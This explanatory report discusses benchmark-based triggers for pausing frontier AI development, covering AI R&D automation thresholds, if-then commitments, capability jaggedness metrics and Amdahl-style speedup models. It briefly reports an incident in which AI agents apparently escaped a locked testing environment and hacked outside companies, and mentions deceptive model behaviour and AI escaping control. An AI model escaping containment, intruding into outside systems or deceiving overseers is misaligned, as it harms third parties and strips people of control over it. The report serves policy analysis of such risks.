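# Uneven AI capabilities and benchmark scores as triggers for pausing AI development

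## What is a pause trigger, and why tie one to a test score?

A pause trigger is a condition, set in advance, that would halt or delay AI development if met. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some proposals call for a pause shortly before AI can take over AI research, with a test score used to judge when that point is near.

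These tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. SWE-bench is a standard example from software engineering. As Favaro and Clark of Anthropic describe it in *When AI builds itself* (2026), a model receives the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report, and has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. The score is the percentage of bugs the model fixes.

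### The work that AI would take over

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce new AI models. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held an expert workshop on automating this work. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), divides the work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, puzzle over unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets.

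They also order the tasks roughly by how hard each seems to automate, from easiest to hardest: engineering, running experiments, ideation (proposing experiments and drawing lessons from them), and strategy and leadership (setting a direction and choosing priorities for a whole research programme). AI has fully automated AI R&D only when it can do strategy and leadership too.

The automation threshold is the point at which AI can do most AI R&D without people, or speeds it up dramatically. One can happen without the other, and *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) accepts either. In that paper, AI crosses the threshold when it can do all the tasks of the main research teams at a top AI company for a similar total cost, or when it makes capabilities improve dramatically faster than they did in 2022–2024, by whatever mechanism.

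Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, separate the two events and define each more tightly:

- AI agents have automated most of a lab's research and engineering if the lab would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers.
- AI agents can dramatically accelerate progress if they can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year. They must do so with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. "Catastrophic" here means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions.

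A lab could meet the first definition while its remaining staff still chose every research direction. The second definition may be much harder to meet, and Clymer and colleagues say AI may never meet it.

It is still disputed whether heavy automation leads to runaway speed. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop expected compounding gains, with AI raising research productivity tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. Others expected a plateau, or a bottleneck in whatever work people still have to do. For example, if AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only ten times faster.

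Automation and acceleration are also dangerous for different reasons. With automation, people see and understand less of how new models are developed, while acceleration leaves companies and governments less time to notice and respond to new dangers. Anyone writing a trigger therefore has to decide which of the two it is for.

### Why wait at all?

If automated AI research is dangerous, that is an obvious reason to stop well before it. The case for waiting rests on what more capable AI could do in the meantime. In *AI pause*, Grace (2026) collects the reasons she hears from people who want a pause, but not yet. They say a late pause would give researchers the most advanced AI possible to help with safety work. There may be only enough "pausing credit" for a few months, and an early pause would use it up. The public might also turn against AI safety altogether if a costly pause came when no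 danger was in sight. Grace finds all these reasons questionable and wants to pause as soon as possible. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, thinks a pause soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He worries that a fruitless pause would make the next one harder to get.

However, there is a risk of a feedback loop. Karnofsky estimates that the top frontier teams each had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers in 2024. An AI that could do their work might add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands more, because a company can run many copies at once. Those copies would help build a better model, which would be even better at the same work. A company or country a few months ahead could end up with vastly more capable AI than anyone else, and development methods might change too fast for people to check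 whether the new systems had acquired goals of their own.

Timing a pause is difficult because the benefit and the danger of waiting come from much the same ability. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that an AI smart enough to speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research. It will probably do more for capabilities, since gains there are easier to measure and AI tends to be best at what is easy to measure. If he is right, the period when waiting helps is followed almost immediately by the period when it is too late to pause. Pausing a year late is also worse than pausing a year early, because an early pause gives up some useful help, while a late one may come after AI has already started to accelerate its own development. Trying to time a pause is therefore worthwhile only if somebody can tell, with tolerable accuracy,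 how far off the threshold is.

### From coordinated pausing to tripwires

The idea of making a pause conditional on test results is older than the worry about any particular score. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), set out a scheme in five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of these tests, meaning that it turns out to have such a capability, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and publishes no related research.
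3. Other developers receive notice and pause their work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only once certain safety thresholds have been reached.

Unlike a general moratorium, this stops nothing until a model fails a test. Alaga and Schuett describe versions that range from voluntary restraint under public pressure to a legal duty, but they don't set the threshold for a pause. They argue that it should be very high, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that a dangerous model falls below it. They call setting the threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme. They also cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though such agreement is easier to reach while "sufficiently"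 is undefined.

If-then commitments generalize this idea. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) gives the template: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. His main example is a model that could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Such commitments are politically attractive because people can support them without agreeing on when such a model will arrive. The safeguards are required only once it does, and until then the developer has to do little beyond running tests. By 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks along these lines. OpenAI's included a "critical" level at which further development would stop, and Anthropic's included a pledge to pause that the company no longer makes.

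Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. He proposes that a good one should connect to a plausible threat, that the potential damage should be very high, that the safeguards should be hard to put in place, that the capability might emerge fairly soon, and that its description should be exact enough to guide the design of a test. Automating or dramatically accelerating AI R&D is one of his six candidates. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

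Karnofsky's most useful addition is the limit eval, the hardest test of a dangerous capability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. Most tests are much easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on one almost certainly lacks the capability, but a model that does well may or may not have it. Such a "rule-out test" stops being reassuring once models pass it. Karnofsky argues that if a model passes even the limit eval, there is no practical way left to show that it is safe, and developers should act as if they had crossed the tripwire.

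Others have been warier of specifying a trigger in advance. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (November 2024) would let government AI safety institutes decide when AI is too close to escaping control. One reader objected that this put off the crucial detail. Clymer and colleagues describe their own thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". There is still an argument for committing early. According to *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* (2025), AI models had by then done, or nearly done, what a sensible person in 2020 would have listed as reasons to stop, such as behaving in ways that look deceptive, but nobody had written such a list and development continued.

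### The employees' letter of July 2026

The idea spread from policy papers to the companies' own staff in the summer of 2026. In June, Favaro and Clark wrote that AI able to design and build its own successor could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

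A week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web, and 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They believe there is a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to build the technical and governmental tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that they are asking to prepare these mechanisms, not to slow development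 now.

The letter contains no threshold, and this was the strongest criticism from Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They take the signatories' fears seriously and want the government to start preparing. But they find "pacing" a vague word for what would be a drastic step, given how much good advanced AI could do. They also fear that politicians acting in a panic will adopt a crude measure, like the ban on AI data centres that some had recently proposed. They would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds based on rigorous analysis. They point out that people disagree about pacing partly because they make different predictions about how far automation can go. People who disagree about that can still agree on what should happen at a given level of automation.

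### What a score offers, and what it would have to do

A benchmark score seems a natural way to define such a threshold because it is a number that parties can agree on beforehand, which leaves less to argue about afterwards. It can be public, and outsiders can repeat the test. This matters a great deal if companies in several countries are to stop under the same conditions, since none of them will take a rival's word for how automated its research is. The alternative is evidence from inside the companies, such as how large a task they hand over to AI or how they divide computing power between human and AI projects. Toner and colleagues judge that this evidence reflects real use better than any benchmark does, but that much of it is proprietary and hard to collect consistently. Benchmarks can also give earlier notice, because a model can do a task before a company reorganises its work around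 it.

To do the job, though, a trigger has to be readable on the day, give enough warning and track the right capability.

A test is readable on the day if it gives a clear answer about the newest model when somebody has to decide whether to pause. Karnofsky notes that a model may seem to lack an ability only because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, or may seem to have one because it memorised similar tasks in training. Companies also often use a new model for their own research before they release it, so a score published on release day may describe a system that has been speeding up the development of its successor for weeks or months.

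How much warning a trigger should give depends on how long it takes to act. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the relevant safety practices need over two years of preparation. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest that the tripwire is fairly near, before anyone has clearly crossed it. *AI breakout time*, a proposal of September 2026, sets the threshold by the amount of warning left. It borrows from the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The most capable AI allowed under a pause would have to be, by the best estimate, two to three years short of dangerous, so that the true figure would still be at least one year if the estimate was badly off. The margin has to be wide because AI helps to build AI, so the last fifth of the way to dangerous AI should go faster than the fifth before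 it. The proposal also puts fully self-improving AI only one to two years away at current rates, which would mean that the right moment for such a trigger has already passed.

Tracking the right capability may be the hardest of these demands. Toner and colleagues found several benchmarks for the engineering rung of their ladder and a few for running experiments, but they knew of none for ideation or for strategy and leadership. They warn that evidence about those upper rungs may appear only shortly before full automation. In practice, anyone writing a trigger today would have to measure the lower rungs and infer the rest, which is sound only if a model's abilities rise more or less together.

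## How uneven are AI capabilities, and can the unevenness be measured?

AI models do some very hard things well and some easy things badly. This is usually called jaggedness, meaning that a model's capability profile (its level on each of many kinds of task) is uneven compared with human abilities. A coding test therefore doesn't necessarily show how close a model is to being able to choose research directions.

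The term "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group did realistic work, some of them with GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who had it completed 12% more tasks on average, worked 25% faster and produced better work. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. How hard a task seemed to people was a poor guide to whether the AI could do it.

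That frontier has since moved a long way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which AI overtook experts. In late 2023, experts scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, the best models were ahead. Other gaps were still wide in 2026, when robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. Any capability profile therefore describes AI at one point in time, and some of its gaps may close within a year or two.

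### From a profile to a single number

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness. They work at Google DeepMind and take human performance as the yardstick. People are uneven too, since nobody is equally good at everything, so the comparison is with a whole population. A model that is better than people by the same margin at every task counts as smooth, and so does one that is equally worse at everything. The method has five steps:

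1. Choose the tasks. They can represent cognitive abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the work for which people actually use AI.
2. Find the average human score μ on each task and the standard deviation σ, which shows how widely people's scores vary. The people can be ordinary adults or experts.
3. Convert the model's score x into z = (x − μ) / σ, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average. Cut off values beyond a limit C, for example 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not swamp the rest. The resulting set of z values is the jaggedness profile.
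4. Calculate the jaggedness index, J = √[(1/N) Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²], where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z values. J is simply the standard deviation of the profile, so 0 means perfectly smooth.
5. Do the same for the next model and subtract the old J from the new one, to see whether models are becoming more or less jagged.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models. Humans averaged 6.24 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. The visual puzzles come from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark.

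| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (z) | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles (z) | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and also smoother, because it improved more on its weaker one. But two tasks are only enough to illustrate the method. Morris and colleagues leave measuring a full profile to later work, so no current model has a reliable J yet.

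The cut-off also hides unevenness at the capability levels that matter for a pause. Suppose a model is far better than the best human programmers but only slightly better than the best research planners. If both z values exceed 3, the method sets both to 3 and measures the model as perfectly smooth. As models pass human level on more tasks, J would fall towards zero even if their abilities were becoming more uneven.

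A low J is not reassuring in itself either. A smooth model may be able to carry out a complex plan that needs many skills, without the human help that a jagged model may keep needing to fill its gaps. But Morris and colleagues warn that a sharp spike in coding and other AI R&D skills could be a sign of AI that improves itself, and someone tracking only the general level would miss it. A trigger would have to be based on the profile of skills, especially those that AI research needs.

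### What an average conceals

Suppose two models take tests of five research skills, each scored from 0 to 100:

| Skill | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 70 | 90 |
| Running experiments | 70 | 90 |
| Analysing results | 70 | 90 |
| Proposing experiments | 70 | 70 |
| Choosing a research direction | 70 | 10 |
| **Average** | **70** | **70** |

A trigger based on the average would treat these models the same, although model A is passable at everything and model B is an excellent assistant that needs someone to tell it what to work on. If each score were an independent chance of completing one step, and a project required all five steps, A would complete about 17% of its projects and B about 5%.

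The standard deviation of the scores does distinguish the two models, at 0 for A and 31 for B. But it does not show which abilities are weak. If we swapped B's scores for coding and research direction, the average and standard deviation would stay the same, but the model would have good judgement and hardly any ability to act on it.

An average can also reach a trigger too early or without warning. If the trigger is an average of 76, Model B would reach it by scoring 100 on its three best skills, without getting any better at choosing a research direction. That would be a false alarm if the trigger was meant to detect full automation. If the trigger is 85, a later version of B could score 90 on everything except research direction, where it still scores 10, and average 74. If one advance in training then closed that gap, the average would jump to 90, passing the trigger with no warning. How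 much the gap slowed research in the meantime would depend on how easily people could choose the direction themselves.

Real measurements show such gaps even among engineering tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at where coding agents remain uneven at AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. From the 46% figure alone, OpenAI could tell little about which jobs it could safely hand over to the agents.

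### Why gaps can survive a rising average

Adding more tests helps, but some tasks will always fall between them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) works out mathematically how this affects someone who knows a model's average quality but not where it is weak.

He places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer varies along the line as a random walk (a Brownian motion), so tasks tend to have less similar answers the farther apart they are. The AI has the correct answer at points scattered randomly along the line with an average density of λ. Everywhere else, its best estimate lies on a straight line between the answers at the nearest known points on either side. For a task at distances a and b from those two points, the expected squared error is ab / (a + b). This error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap,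 and it averages X/6 over a gap of length X.

Users encounter an average error of 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) suggested by the average gap length of 1/λ. A randomly chosen task is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one, because long gaps take up more of the line, so the gap around a random task is on average 2/λ long. Gans compares this to crossing a bridge with one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long one, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres.

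Gans treats the scaling-up of AI as an increase in λ, which lowers the error at each task or leaves it unchanged. Average performance improves, but the relative unevenness stays the same. If the builders double the number of pylons, for example, the spans become 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer one.

This last result depends on the assumption that knowledge is scattered at random. Developers choose what to train on and can target known weaknesses, so real gaps might close faster than in the model, though gaps that nobody measures might last longer. The doubling of the error also disappears if a test samples tasks in the same proportions as real work does. For a trigger on AI R&D, that would mean drawing the test from researchers' daily work, including tasks that are hard to score.

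### Failing at easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all at Google, looked for weak spots in AI models by writing 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

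The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would be right on all four tries at each of the four variants, which requires 16 correct answers. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 99% chance of being right each time would get 16 in a row only 85% of the time. But the stricter measure also shows large differences between models that look small in the ordinary score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when it had to be right every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

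Errors in visual perception, mostly miscounting objects and misjudging positions or directions, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency score rose by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3 points on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

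People also tended to do worse in the categories where models did better. Across 19 categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which the models did poorly.

These results show that weak spots exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong. People working alone with pen and paper got 91% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' score on a single try, and nobody tested whether people could be right 16 times in a row. The results also have limited relevance to AI research, because a research agent can write a program to count things and can check its own work.

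### Does one general ability explain most of it?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is a serious objection to placing much weight on the unevenness of AI capabilities. The research group Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between those from the same category (0.79). If one underlying ability explains most of this correlation, a good coding test also provides a lot of information about a model's abilities in other areas.

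Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores and called the common element the general factor, or g. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. The strict version of the idea, which *AI Cartography* (2026) presents as a hypothesis to test, is that a single factor accounts for everything that scores on different benchmarks have in common.

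The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts this idea to practical use. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 (not the standard deviation above). When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. With α = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty would score 73%, and a model two units above it would score 88%.

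Ho and colleagues estimated these values from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. Because the benchmarks have models in common, the method can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test. The formula depends only on differences, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model. On this scale, Epoch AI finds that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166.

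A single capability index explained a surprisingly large share of the variation between models, averaging 71% for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. The index was fitted to these same scores, so it would probably explain somewhat less of the variation in new ones. But Ho and colleagues also used their capability estimates to predict time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, and the fit was good there too (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect).

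Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reaches a lower figure using a different method, principal component analysis. This finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation in scores, then the next best combination uncorrelated with the first. The first captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight, as one would expect of a general ability. The second was much weaker and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues saw something similar in their formula's errors: Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing test, and worse on a test that involves images.

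AI benchmarks often cover models released years apart, and newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI acknowledges that this inflates the correlations between benchmarks. Similarly, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary among children of all ages because both grow with age. Epoch AI also acknowledges that benchmark scores might correlate less among models released close together, which are the ones a trigger would have to tell apart. Studies have also found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 analyses, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found only one.

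### What a general factor leaves open

Models can be jagged even if there is a very strong general factor, because that factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness is about how they differ from people. If every model is bad at counting objects, the ECI formula assigns a high difficulty to counting tests. The correlations between benchmark scores would still be close to perfect if all the models shared that gap and improved together.

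A model with a high general score can still fail almost completely at something people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the connected shapes in a picture. Three people averaged 96%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine puzzles, and Claude Fable 5 solved three, although it had the highest ECI of any model that Epoch AI had rated by mid-August 2026. These results call for some caution, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention than others, and these models are no longer the newest.

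The opposite error is also possible. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A company could in principle train a model narrowly for AI research, and that model might stay below a general threshold while doing the work the threshold was meant to catch. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which would identify some specialised models, but only in fields with enough benchmarks.

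How well benchmark scores predict research skills that have no benchmark depends on why the scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" one, a single ability underlies all the others, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are unrelated, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same under either explanation. Epoch AI sees Claude's distinctive profile as weak evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

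In the deep world, a rising score on engineering tests would be reasonable evidence that AI would also get better at proposing experiments and setting research directions. In the contingent world, those skills would improve only when developers found ways to train them, so a company that did could cross the automation threshold with hardly any change in the index.

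## Why can a high score coexist with little automation of research?

An AI that writes code ten times as fast as a person does not make research ten times as fast, because researchers spend much of their time on other tasks. The overall speedup depends heavily on how much of the research the AI can do.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described the same limit for computers in which many processors share a job but cannot split all of it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies his formula to AI agents, with human thinking about unfamiliar problems as the part that cannot be split:

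speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of pre-AI working time spent on tasks AI can do, and s is the factor by which AI speeds up those tasks. If a project used to take a year, the human part still takes 1 − p years, and the AI part now takes p/s years.

| | s = 5 | s = 10 | s = 50 | Instant AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| p = 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |

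If AI can do 60% of the work, speeding up that part 50 times instead of 5 raises the overall speedup only from 1.9 to 2.4 times. But if AI speeds up its part 10 times, increasing that part from 60% to 90% of the work raises the overall speedup from 2.2 to 5.3 times. The overall gain is even more limited when AI can do only a small part of the job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design, in which engineers spend a fifth of their time producing candidate designs. An AI that does this 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times faster.

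Once a model can do most of the tasks in a benchmark, further gains mostly speed up those same tasks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make the code that trains a small AI run faster. According to Favaro and Clark, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. They caution against reading this as a real-world training speed-up. If such tuning took a tenth of researchers' time, even an AI that did it instantly would make research only 11% faster.

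By contrast, p rises when AI learns to do a kind of work it could not do before, such as choosing research directions. Research could then speed up sharply while the coding score stayed the same.

Nobody has a good measure of how much AI research can be automated. Epoch AI has made a start by listing over sixty AI R&D tasks in six categories and rating from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each. Favaro and Clark suspect that the part only people can do is small. They argue that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If only people could do 5% of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 20 times.

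The work left to humans can also grow. Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop had a more general version of this in mind, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model. In this model, each time AI takes over some tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks wouldn't include this new work.

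### When one kind of work can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same tasks in the same proportions, but researchers can change the mix. If experiments come to take little effort, a researcher can run a hundred instead of thinking hard about which three to run. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl, which makes the similar point that people may use extra processing power to take on more work in the same time instead of finishing the same work sooner.

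Economists describe this flexibility with a constant-elasticity production function. The elasticity of substitution, written here as ε, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. With p and s as before,

speed-up = [p × s^(ε−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(ε−1)).

At ε = 0, the tasks are like left and right shoes, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As ε approaches 1, it becomes s^p, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. Above 1, the tasks are more like butter and margarine. The elasticity makes an enormous difference to the earlier examples:

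| ε | p = 0.6, s = 5 | p = 0.6, s = 50 | p = 0.6, s = 10 | p = 0.9, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| 0.61 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 30.4 | 6.4 | 9.1 |

A tenfold rise in s improves the total by about a quarter at ε = 0 but quadruples it at ε = 1, so a score that tracks s would be a much better guide to the pace of research at ε = 1.

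These figures assume that researchers move their time to wherever it helps most. With p = 0.6, s = 10 and ε = 0, they would cut the time they spend on AI-assisted work from 60% to 13% and put the rest into the work that AI can't do. If they kept their old timetable, research would not speed up at all, because the human tasks would get done no faster. At ε = 0.61, keeping the old timetable would give a speed-up of 2.6 instead of 3.1. A company that has just acquired a powerful model may therefore see little benefit at first and more once its staff reorganise their work, even if the model stays the same.

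Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, took the value of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation and considers anything from 0 to 0.83 plausible. If AI can do 60% of the work, the highest possible speed-up is 2.5 times at ε = 0, about 10 times at 0.61 and about 220 times at 0.83. There is little evidence for choosing between these values. The automation models that Tadepalli draws on rely on estimates of how capital replaces labour in the wider economy. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether computing power can replace researchers in AI research itself, and their estimates range from hardly at all to quite easily.

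Tadepalli adds that AI workers need chips to run on, a limit that test scores rarely reflect. Suppose AI could do 95% of research tasks, but a company had only enough chips for its AI to do as much work as its existing staff. Research output could then at most double. A model can therefore pass every test and still automate little research if it is too expensive to run in bulk.

Tadepalli also asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and researchers. In his model, this requires both the share of tasks that AI can do and its output per chip to grow fast enough. In 200,000 simulations with different assumptions, both grew fast enough 49% of the time, and output per chip was the tighter constraint in 80% of them. He warns against reading 49% as a probability, since the data are weak and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. But if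 he is right about the constraint, someone watching for runaway progress should closely track the cost of running AI, which the percentage of tasks solved does not measure.

### What eight times as much code implies

The best-known attempt to apply these formulas to a real company starts from a figure in Favaro and Clark's essay. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as much code per person per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021–2024. Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

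In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, published a note on what the figure implies about research. METR (2026) describes such notes as unpolished and not necessarily the organisation's view, and Kwa says that some of his colleagues disagree with him. He estimates researcher uplift, the factor by which all researchers would have to speed up at everything to match what AI does for them. He makes four assumptions:

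- Researchers spent half their time coding before AI, which is roughly the median answer when he asks people.
- AI does not speed up any of their other work.
- They divide their time in the way that most helps research.
- A line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

In the Cobb-Douglas case, uplift is then 8^0.5, or 2.83. Other elasticities give almost the same answer:

| ε | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
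|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor replacement for other research work, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it and more on the other work. Producing eight times as much code then requires them to code 23 times faster. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their time coding, and the same eightfold increase implies a much smaller speed-up per hour.

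Kwa acknowledges that this agreement is partly a coincidence. Uplift is least sensitive to the elasticity when code output has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4, which is close to 8. If Anthropic's code output reached 20 times its old level, the same formulas would give an uplift from 3.4 to 6.0 across the elasticities in the table.

He also uses the figure to narrow down the elasticity. If Amdahl's law held strictly between coding and other work, researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. At ε = 0.3, they would be spending only 3.5% of their time coding, which he finds implausibly low. He concludes that ε is at least 0.5. One reader pointed out that anyone confident that code cannot replace other research so easily could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing a lot of code that isn't worth writing.

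The assumption about the value of code is doubtful too. AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, and when Kwa allows for this, uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. Applying that factor as well lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that longer code explains most of the increase in output, because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times its old level, and output has more than tripled since.

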